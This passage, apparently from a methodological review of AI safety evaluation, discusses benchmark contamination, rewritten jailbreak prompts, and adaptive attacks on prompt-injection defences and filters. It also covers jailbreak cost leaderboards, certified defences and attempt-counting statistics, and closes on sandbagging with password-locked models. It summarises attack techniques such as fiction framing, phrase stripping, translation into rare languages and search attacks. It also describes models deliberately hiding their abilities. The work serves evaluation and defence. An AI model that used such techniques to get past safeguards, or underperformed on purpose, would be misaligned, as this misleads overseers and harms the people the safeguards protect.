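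Even among public sets, the error rate varied widely with the kind of prompt. Across all the filters, it was between 9% and 28% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but 57% for jailbreaks that people had posted online. Both sets are public, so publication can't explain that difference. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination, and that a shift in the kind of prompt or fitting to a familiar style could also produce the gap between public and unseen prompts.

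The cause of Qwen3Guard's misses matters less for an upper bound on risk than for research. If real attackers write like Young's team, Qwen3Guard misses about two thirds of their requests, whatever the cause. But if the new prompts are unusually hard, or some of them are harmless, this estimate is too high, and the study has no sample of real attacks to check it against.

### Rewriting the public prompts

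A better comparison rewrites the public prompts without changing the request. Golchin and Wetter (2026) did this with three well-known sets in *Intent Laundering*. They noticed that the prompts are full of alarming phrases that few real criminals would use, such as an explicit wish to avoid getting caught. They used a language model to remove these phrases and move each request into an invented setting. The table shows the average attack success rate for ten models.

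| Test set | Prompts used | As published | Rewritten once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models react mostly to the phrases, not to the intent behind them. One weakness is that the same language model rewrote the prompts and judged the responses, but judge error is unlikely to explain the jump. The judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 90% of 100 responses. Even if every disagreement were a false alarm, the rates would fall by only around ten points. The standard was also stricter for responses to the rewritten prompts, which had to be usable as well as unsafe.

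Each rewrite in the comparison changes both the wording and the setting, and disguising a request as fiction is itself an attack. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rise comes from removing the alarming words and how much from the disguise. Testing versions that change only one of the two would separate the two effects.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested much plainer rewrites. They took 370 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and made four further versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. The paraphrases came from translating the request into another language and back, so nobody had designed them to get past a refusal. They sent all five versions to five models.

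Paraphrasing the prompts barely changed the mean rate of harmful responses, which was 12.4% for the published wording and 11.1% for the paraphrases. If the models had only memorised refusals to the published sentences, the paraphrases should have produced more harmful responses. Contamination with the exact wording therefore doesn't seem to explain the low scores of these five models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

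The contrast with Golchin and Wetter is sharpest for GPT-4o, which both teams tested. Its harm rate was 5.4% on Zhou and colleagues' published prompts, 7.0% on their paraphrases and 6.2% on their indirect questions. In Golchin and Wetter's tests, it rose from 0% to 81% on AdvBench when the requests were disguised. Part of the difference may arise because Zhou and colleagues cut responses off after 256 tokens, which can remove harmful details. But the results would also make sense if models learn to refuse requests that look like the public ones, as paraphrases do and disguised requests don't. In that case, deleting the public prompts from the training data would not solve the problem.

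Averages also hide changes to individual requests. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests that were safe as published became unsafe in at least one other version. Counting a request as unsafe if any of its five versions was unsafe raised the harm rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 14.9% to 27.8%. The increase comes mainly from making more attempts, since one version chosen at random revealed only about half of the requests that were unsafe in any version. Even so, a score based on one wording understates the risk from an attacker who is willing to rephrase.

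Zhou and colleagues added several controls that other comparisons should copy. They sent the published wording five times to two of the models, and none of the 370 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe, so random variation can't explain the new failures. A judge found that 92% of the paraphrases kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. They also rewrote 250 harmless prompts, and between 6% and 18% of these met a new refusal. This suggests that rewording makes models less predictable in both directions, although the harmless prompts were about other topics.

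Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, avoid that mismatch by writing harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. They found that paraphrasing the ambiguous versions easily changed the responses. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) applies the same principle to AILuminate. It keeps each prompt's harmful goal and hazard category but recasts the prompt as a task such as commentary or translation. As with Golchin and Wetter's rewrites, the new frame is meant to hide the goal, so any rise would combine the effects of unfamiliar wording and a stronger attack.

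In *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (2026), three language models each rewrote cases from a set of 100 in which an AI agent had behaved unsafely. The difficulty of the new cases depended on which model rewrote them, but the tested models ranked in much the same order. A ranking may therefore hold when the rewriter changes, but a gap measured with one rewriter can't serve as a general correction to estimated risk.

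### Near-duplicates and the size of a test set

Golchin and Wetter used only 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts because the rest were too similar to the ones they kept. Under a strict similarity threshold, more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts have a near-duplicate in the set. Under a looser threshold, only 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

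Duplicates make overfitting easier, because a developer who fixes a system's response to one prompt also fixes its response to the duplicates. Like other related prompts, they also weaken the upper bound. After a run with no failures, the bound is 1.4% for 207 prompts, rather than the 0.57% for all 520. Duplicates can also spoil a held-out set. If an evaluator splits such a list at random, many hidden prompts will have duplicates in the public half, so a system fitted to that half will do well on both.

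### Private and refreshed test sets

MLCommons (2026) reports that BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmarks, gave 26 benchmarks a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. Benchmarks lose their value when developers train on them or when every system gets nearly the same score. MLCommons' own AILuminate, which has reserve prompts that can replace its confidential ones, received 75.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) publishes results from 17 benchmarks but keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. It also uses fresh attacks from the company's public contests, in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. In the November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. The contests keep the attacks up to date, but they are expensive, with more than a million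 dollars paid in prizes, and a change in the score between contests may reflect different attackers as well as safer models.

When test prompts are private, outsiders can't check whether they are realistic, whether many are duplicates or whether the judge scores responses to them fairly. NIST notes that sharing data on a representative subset of tasks lets outsiders examine part of the test while the rest stays hidden. Ghosh and colleagues took a similar approach for AILuminate by publishing 10% of a practice set.

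Private prompts also become less private with use, because an evaluator testing a commercial model usually has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. Google DeepMind (2026) is trying out an alternative with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others, in which a Gemini model is tested on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment. This guards against contamination with the hidden prompts, but it can't prevent selection if the developer submits successive versions and sees each score.

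### What a matched comparison needs

The gap between a system's scores on public and hidden prompts measures overfitting to particular items only if the two sets differ solely in whether the developer could see them. AILuminate comes close, because Ghosh and colleagues drew its practice and official sets of 12,000 prompts each at random from one pool. If a system responds harmfully to about 2% of prompts and the prompts are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 0.2 percentage points, so a gap of half a point would be noticeable. Publishing every system's score on both sets would show how much each developer had fitted its system to the practice prompts.

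Two details of AILuminate could distort this gap. AILuminate let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of a common seed, and a random draw can put variants of the same seed in both sets, which would hide some of the overfitting. Assigning all variants of a seed to the same set avoids this. The team also tuned its automated judge on responses to practice prompts, so the judge may be more accurate on that set. Experts would have to label responses from both sets to rule this out.

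Evaluators who write new hidden prompts years later can't draw them from the original pool, but they can measure the difference in difficulty with a control system, such as an old model finished before either set existed. Suppose the control does harm on 10% of the public prompts and 12% of the new ones, while the system under test goes from 2% to 9%. About two points of that seven-point increase seem to come from difficulty, and the other five may come from overfitting. This is a rough estimate, since harder prompts need not affect both systems equally. A model deliberately trained on the public prompts can serve as a positive control.

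Even identical scores on the public and unseen prompts are limited evidence of safety. If the same writers produced both sets, the prompts share a style, and a developer can fit a system to that style without creating a gap between the scores. AILuminate's prompts represent naive users and users with a basic knowledge of safety measures. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted attacks to a specific model would get unsafe responses at a substantially higher rate.

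Evaluators can calculate a conservative bound without knowing the size of the gap, by using only the hidden score. If 600 independent hidden prompts produce no harm in a single test, the upper bound is 0.5% for the population the prompts came from. But developers who fail will want to try again. Evaluators might allow for this by following Xu and Liu's proof, which bounds overfitting by counting the different sequences of scores a developer could receive.

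If the evaluator reports only whether each version passed, and testing ends with the first pass, a developer starting a third attempt has learned only that the first two versions failed. The choice of the third version can't depend on the hidden prompts in any other way, so the simple correction for versions chosen in advance is valid again. If the evaluator allows five attempts, each needs a 99% bound instead of a 95% one, which raises the bound for 600 clean tests from 0.5% to about 0.8%. The evaluator must not reveal which prompts failed or how many, and must replace the hidden set once the attempts run out.

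## Repeating safety tests with stronger attacks

Hidden prompts stop developers from tuning a system to pass the test, but real attackers can adapt their attacks to the system. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, therefore calls for testing with both held-out and adaptive attacks. Held-out attacks test whether a defence works on new attacks of a known type, while adaptive attacks test whether it does more than suppress those its designers expected.

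### Lessons from image classifiers

Attackers can fool an image classifier by changing an image very slightly. The usual attack calculates a gradient, the direction of change that most increases the classifier's error, and follows it step by step. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference whose designers claimed they could withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven made the gradient useless without removing the weakness, and modified attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all 13 defences they studied, using simpler attacks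 than the designers had tried. They concluded that no automatic procedure can replace carefully tuning the attack to each defence.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is too weak to test a defence. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, and an attacker allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed. If either attacker does worse than this, a low success rate reflects a poor attack. Evaluators can make these checks without knowing the true risk.

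### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for 12 published defences of language models. Some defend against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The team chose defences that cover a wide range of techniques. Three add protective wording to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four put a separate filter around the model, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. In the original tests, which used fixed lists of attacks or generic search methods, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero.

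All of the team's attacks repeat a cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. They differ in who or what does the revising:

- Gradient attacks use the target model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train an attacking language model on the scores of its own attempts.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite earlier attempts in light of the target's responses, for up to 800 queries.
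- Human attackers revise their attempts by hand.

For each defence, the researchers used the attacks they expected to work best. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including 98% against one that optimises the prompt and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that another team had already reached 100% against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

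The most detailed results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents do simulated office and travel tasks. The researchers compared its fixed attack with their own search on 80 scenarios. The table shows each method's success rate against two of the four models they tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
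|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Anyone who used it to test a defence on that model alone could have credited the defence with a perfect score that the model would have got without it. No successes in 80 independent trials would give an upper bound of 3.7% on the fixed attack's success rate, but the search succeeded at least 47% of the time. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the search took a median of only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

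The human contest had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Part of the human advantage therefore came from having many independent attackers, while the search had only one run per scenario.

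The contest also shows how far an average can be from the worst case. Only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON, although contestants beat every challenge. Reporting the success rate per submission alone would have made the defence look strong.

Automated attacks can also exploit errors in the scoring. In one case, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to rule out false successes like this, and people reviewed disputed results in the contest. Any successful attacks that the scoring missed would make the defences look stronger than they were.

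### What the new tests leave open

Nasr and colleagues did not set out to rank the defences, and most of their figures can't support a ranking because the benchmarks and attacks differ. They conclude that defences based on prompt wording add no robustness, but within AgentDojo, Spotlighting coincided with a fall in attack success from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini. They expect a larger search budget to close such gaps, which is plausible because results vary a lot between runs of the search, but they didn't test it.

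The 12 defences are also not a random sample, so the results don't show what share of all defences would fail. The team left out systems that plan an agent's actions before reading any untrusted text, because its attacks could not succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a preliminary result for a related approach that enforces rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. The attack succeeded 4.2% of the time before it was adapted and 2.6% afterwards. An attacker who adapts should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the fall suggests either chance or a poor adaptation.

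If a stronger attack fails, evaluators need to know how hard the attackers tried. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) sets a good example by naming the one defence that its researchers could not attack adaptively within their budget, so readers can treat that defence as untested rather than robust.

Stronger attacks cannot fix some faults in an evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines which text a defence can read during testing. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the defence had a significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on the text in one internal slot. Evaluators have to check that the defence receives the same information in the test as it would in use.

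### The price of a successful attack

Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plenty of computing power and, in the strongest tests, know how the defence works. They test whether an attack exists but don't estimate how often real attackers would find it. A scammer with only one evening may give up long before making 800 queries, or the company may close the account first. A 95% success rate under these conditions could therefore greatly overstate average risk in real use.

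They reply that a defence should not depend on attackers being poor or lazy. Cryptography also relies on the amount of computation an attack needs, but that amount is far beyond any existing computer, whereas many attackers can get a day on a cluster of graphics processors. This is a fair answer for severe harms, where one successful attack may be enough, but even a modest cost may deter someone who wants a scam email.

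Evaluators can make the disagreement more precise by measuring how much computation a successful attack takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of the target model, any attacking model and the judge. They plot the share of harmful goals achieved against this total and read off the computation needed to reach 50%.

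They compared versions of the model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Reaching 50% success with a gradient attack took 20 times as much computation on the larger model, but a low-compute attack using ready-made templates took only 2.8 times as much. A developer who measured only the gradient attack would report a twentyfold gain in security, even though a sensible attacker would use the templates.

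The important figure is the least effort that a successful attack requires. Testers can try only some of the attacks that the threat model allows, so the lowest figure they find is an upper bound on the true minimum. Like the success rate of a weak attack, it can make the system look safer than it is. Ehghaghi and colleagues also allowed each attack no more than ten steps, while gradient attacks of this kind often run for 500, so "never reached 50%" in their results means only that the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps.

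Computation is a poor measure of human effort, so the UK AI Security Institute has measured expert time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute still broke every system it tested, so the success rate, at 100% both before and after, would not have shown this fortyfold improvement.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

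The research non-profit FAR.AI measures the cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million variants. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

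A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area. To save money, the team first tried each variant on 8 requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it also worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72. The table shows the results for the four main models in July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
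|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they matter because an attacker can choose the weakest model. The expert's variants were universal jailbreaks 12 times as often as random variants on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, so a skilled attacker would need far fewer attempts than the dollar figures imply.

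The exact price of a jailbreak depends heavily on the definition. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber threats on Grok, while an appendix to the technical report gives $206. The $24 figure is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $206 figure assumes an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak, and it counts near-duplicates for less. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

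The figure of $14,000 for the two strongest models comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random variants is a universal jailbreak, then at most 0.3% of the pool are, with 95% confidence. But the pool has 100 million variants, so the result is compatible with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The dollar figure is a bound on average spending, so a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try.

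The published minimum of about $14,200 may be too high even as a bound on the average. The appendix compares an attacker who drops bad variants after 8 requests with one who runs every variant on 103, and the published minimum is about the same for both. But when almost every variant fails, the first attacker needs less than a tenth as many queries. In that case, the report's formula would give about $1,100 for the first attacker, which is still well above the prices for Grok and Gemini but a much weaker deterrent.

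Judge errors push the results in the same direction. In an audit of 600 responses, the automated judge missed 23.6% of those that people considered successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a variant that worked on every request would score 76% on average, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed 33%, so a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average and usually fall below the threshold. These errors may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. They are probably not the whole explanation, because expert variants did reach the threshold in biology on an older version of Grok.

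For the weaker models, the audit included roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged and cleared. If the judge clears most responses in the full test, it misses an even larger share of the harm than it did in the audit. Its miss rate for the Claude and GPT families is unknown, because people found no successful jailbreaks among the 200 audited responses from earlier versions of these models.

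Timm and colleagues state the main limits of their test. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which work best on well-defended models. Their costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. A failure is therefore strong evidence that a model's safeguards are weak, but the test cannot set an upper bound on the risk from attacks outside the pool.

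### Certificates that cover every attack in a set

Testing with better attackers can raise the lower bound on worst-case risk, but an upper bound requires either a proof or the assumption that the testers were at least as capable as the real attackers. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that no attack in a defined set can succeed.

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described for image classifiers in 2019, is the best-known method. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the new noisy copies are still distributed much like the old ones, so the vote can't change much. Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and that a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, receive the winning label. That label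 then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The defender estimates p by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound on it, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong. This works because the defender chooses the noise and can sample it as often as needed. The defender doesn't need to sample attacks, because the proof covers all of them within the radius, including those no one has invented.

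The certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, so evaluators also have to check that the label is correct. If 60 of 1,000 randomly drawn images lack a certificate for the correct label, the upper bound on worst-case risk is about 7.4%, plus a small allowance for certificates that are wrong by chance. This bound holds for new images of the same kind, as long as attackers stay within the certified radius.

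That radius is small. With σ at 0.5 and p at 99%, R is 1.16 when each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee.

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical test to give a different guarantee. It covers one named attack, with a fixed limit on how much the attack may alter an image, and every setting the attacker could choose, such as the number of steps. A model passes if the test rejects the hypothesis that some setting succeeds on more than a share α of all images. An unsafe model, for which that hypothesis is true, should pass with probability at most ζ. In the experiments, α is 10%, ζ is 5% and the sample has 1,000 images. By the paper's formula, a model then passes only if no setting succeeds on more than about 80 of them.

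The test needs no correction for the number of settings, because a model must pass under every one. A developer who picks the best of 20 versions would need such a correction. Trying every setting would be slow, so the researchers use an optimisation method to search for the worst one. Their proof allows for errors in this search by making the threshold stricter, but how much stricter depends on constants that an evaluator would have to work out. More importantly, PROSAC's certificate covers only one attack, so it does not rule out a different attack succeeding within the same limit on changes to the image.

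### Why text is harder to certify

An attacker can replace a language model's whole prompt, but certificates for text usually cover only a limited number of changed characters or words. The defense in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes parts of the input and combines the model's responses to what is left. On Llama 3, this reduced the success rate of gradient attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. That reduction was measured against known attacks, whereas the certificate covers every prompt within a set number of changes.

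A simplified version shows how small that number can be. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, the model sees a random 20 of them each time, and the system takes a majority vote over many such views. If the attacker changes d tokens, a view contains none of the changes with probability

C(100 − d, 20) / C(100, 20).

This is 51% for three changed tokens and 40% for four. Even if every view of the original prompt led to a refusal, the vote is therefore guaranteed to be safe against only three changes. Showing the model fewer tokens would extend the guarantee, but the model would then understand less of each request.

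With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 10²⁰ of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts differ from a given one in exactly three places. Golchin and Wetter's rewrites, which kept the harmful request but changed its wording and setting, would lie far outside the certified set. A small change to a text can also alter its meaning, so guaranteeing that nearby prompts get the same treatment is not always desirable.

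Other certificates for language models depend on assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and combines the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It proposes a weaker assumption, that the attack then fails with at least a stated probability. This fits the two attacks in the study better, but evaluators can measure the probability only for attacks they already have. A persuasive story that still works after a few typing errors may violate the assumption. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also claims a guarantee for a smoothing defence, and evaluators should check which prompts the proof covers and what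 it assumes about them.

A defence described as provable offers no guarantee if its assumptions fail. The original paper on MELON described it as a provable defence against prompt injection. MELON runs an agent a second time with a substitute task and treats actions that appear in both runs as a sign of an attack. Nasr and colleagues' search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time on one model without details of this mechanism, and 95% of the time with them.

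Systems that set an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text can offer a broader guarantee. If the text does not affect which actions the agent takes, no injection can add a new action, however many words the attacker changes. Nasr and colleagues point out that such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a message before it can decide what to do. These systems also do not protect against a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user who sets the task.

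## Experiments on how the test itself is designed

The same model's attack success rate can change by dozens of percentage points depending on how many attempts evaluators make, how they count them and which settings they use. Several teams have measured how much these choices matter.

### More attempts, higher scores

If each reply to a request is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, K replies are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one is harmful is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^K.

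*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt has a probability p = 1% of success. The probability of at least one success in 90 attempts is then about 60%, so the same model and prompt can have a reported success rate of 1% or 60%, depending on the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's open model Llama 2. Huang and colleagues had reported that their own method, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies sampling settings such as the temperature, succeeded on 89% of requests. A gradient attack, which adds a string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But for their own method they generated 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the gradient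 attack they generated a single response. A request that produces a harmful response 1% of the time would succeed 98% of the time with 392 responses and 1% of the time with one.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They argue that a meaningful comparison needs both conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity, which means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. These rates fail the first condition, and a larger sample wouldn't fix a failure of either one.

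The team then repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, sampling 49 responses to each request at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

Both results can hold because extra tries help only on requests that sometimes work. If half of the requests work 38% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, the average is still 20%, but 49 tries per request succeed at least once on 81% of requests. A higher temperature had a similar effect, giving many requests that almost never worked a small chance of working, a change that a test with one response per request would have missed.

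### Repeating the plain request

Many studies compare a jailbreak's success rate with a baseline, the success rate of the unmodified request. The comparison is unfair if the jailbreak gets many tries and the baseline only one. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks this way, with about 50 tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded. On that model, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different judges. The rerun also used a very high temperature, which tends to produce garbled text that a judge may wrongly flag as harmful.

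Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies prohibit, but answering many of them would break no policy. One is "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Of the ten requests on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that refused only the clear violation would have an attack success rate of 90% in that category. Including requests that break no policy makes the estimated risk too high, and this also affects the 83%, since the rerun used the same requests. It also makes the test insensitive, because a model that learned to refuse the clear violation would lower its attack success rate in that category by only ten percentage points.

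Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 plain requests from AdvBench at a more ordinary temperature, the default of a widely used program for running open models. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a harmful answer from Llama 2. With 100 responses per request, a language model following the StrongREJECT criteria counted a success on 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand gave 42%. A scoring model had picked the best response to each request, so the 50% is too low if that model passed over harmful responses.

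An upper bound on risk has to account for the number of attempts an attacker can make. If a model is tested once on each of 50 requests and never fails, the 95% upper bound U on its failure rate for a single attempt is 5.8%. Since U is defined by (1 − U)^50 = 0.05, the corresponding bound for 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − U)^100 = 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, which is valid but useless. If the test instead makes 100 attempts on each request and the attack succeeds at least once on 25 of the 50, the bound is about 62%, assuming the judge is right. This requires 5,000 responses instead of 50, but extrapolating from fewer attempts would need further assumptions about how failures vary between requests.

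### Rankings that reverse

Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to a rule that looks for refusal phrases, in 94 cases according to a trained classifier, and in 4 cases (2.7%) according to the language-model judge. It ranked first of the eight under the rule and the classifier, and last under the language-model judge. In 31 of its 50 final responses, Vicuna, one of the three models, had merely translated the request back into English.

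The classifier could also be stricter than the language model. For DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier found no successes, while the language model found a 37% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so they could not tell which judge was right in each case.

Changing the number of attempts allowed also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for DeepInception. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception could generate only one. When both could generate at most five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole fall.

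DeepInception's rise is smaller than the formula predicts. If each try had a 32% chance of success on every request, at least one of five independent tries would succeed on about 85% of requests (1 − 0.68⁵). The shortfall suggests that the attack fails on some requests however often the attacker repeats it.

Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 requests and ran each experiment once, so they do not claim statistical significance. The gaps of 32 and 50 points between the two attacks are more than three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to the choice of requests. A second run of the same search could still give a different result.

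Most attacks also have their own settings, such as the wording of a template. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, at many settings on 100 requests from HarmBench. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a code and then sends the request in that code.

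| Attack and target | Average setting | Best setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings succeed on different requests, and that defenders should use the last column. The advice is sound, because an attacker can try one setting after another. Their explanation is less certain, because the last column also allows more attempts, which alone could account for the increase. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average setting succeeded on 2.7% of requests. If every request had that chance at each of the 36 settings, at least one attempt would succeed on 63% of requests, more than the 43% in the table. Repeating the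 best setting 36 times would show how much the variety of settings adds.

### Small samples and hidden settings

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that common sets of harmful prompts typically have 100 to 500 items, and that some studies use only part of a set, in one case just 40 items. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so two systems that score 45% and 55% on such a set could be equally safe. The researchers accept that small sets take fewer resources to run and can reveal large effects. Fifty requests can show that an attack nearly always works but, as the 5.8% bound above illustrates, are too few to show that an attack almost never works.

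Settings that studies seldom report can matter as much as sample size. Beyer and colleagues ran the same gradient attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable configurations, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. The configurations differed in the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins, the characters the attack could use and the precision of the model's stored weights. Removing the system message, the instructions placed before the conversation, lowered the rate from 77% to 47%. An evaluator who leaves out a system message that the model will have in use could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

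Many evaluations also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. It then gives the same reply every time, so repeating a prompt adds no information. Chat services normally sample at random, and a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still give harmful answers in a noticeable share of real replies. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several responses under realistic conditions.

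They also found that one mishandled space could reduce the success rate of an attack on Llama 2 by 28%. The space disappears when a program displays the text, so nobody reading the transcripts would notice the mistake. Running the attack first on an older model with a known success rate, as a positive control, could reveal the mistake, because the rate would come out too low.

### Positive controls for hidden abilities

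Evaluators also need positive controls when they test for dangerous abilities such as hacking, because a model may have an ability without showing it, which would make the estimated risk too low. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. These models serve as controls because researchers can use the password to measure their full ability. Researchers can then try to recover that ability without the password, which is called elicitation, and measure how well they succeed.

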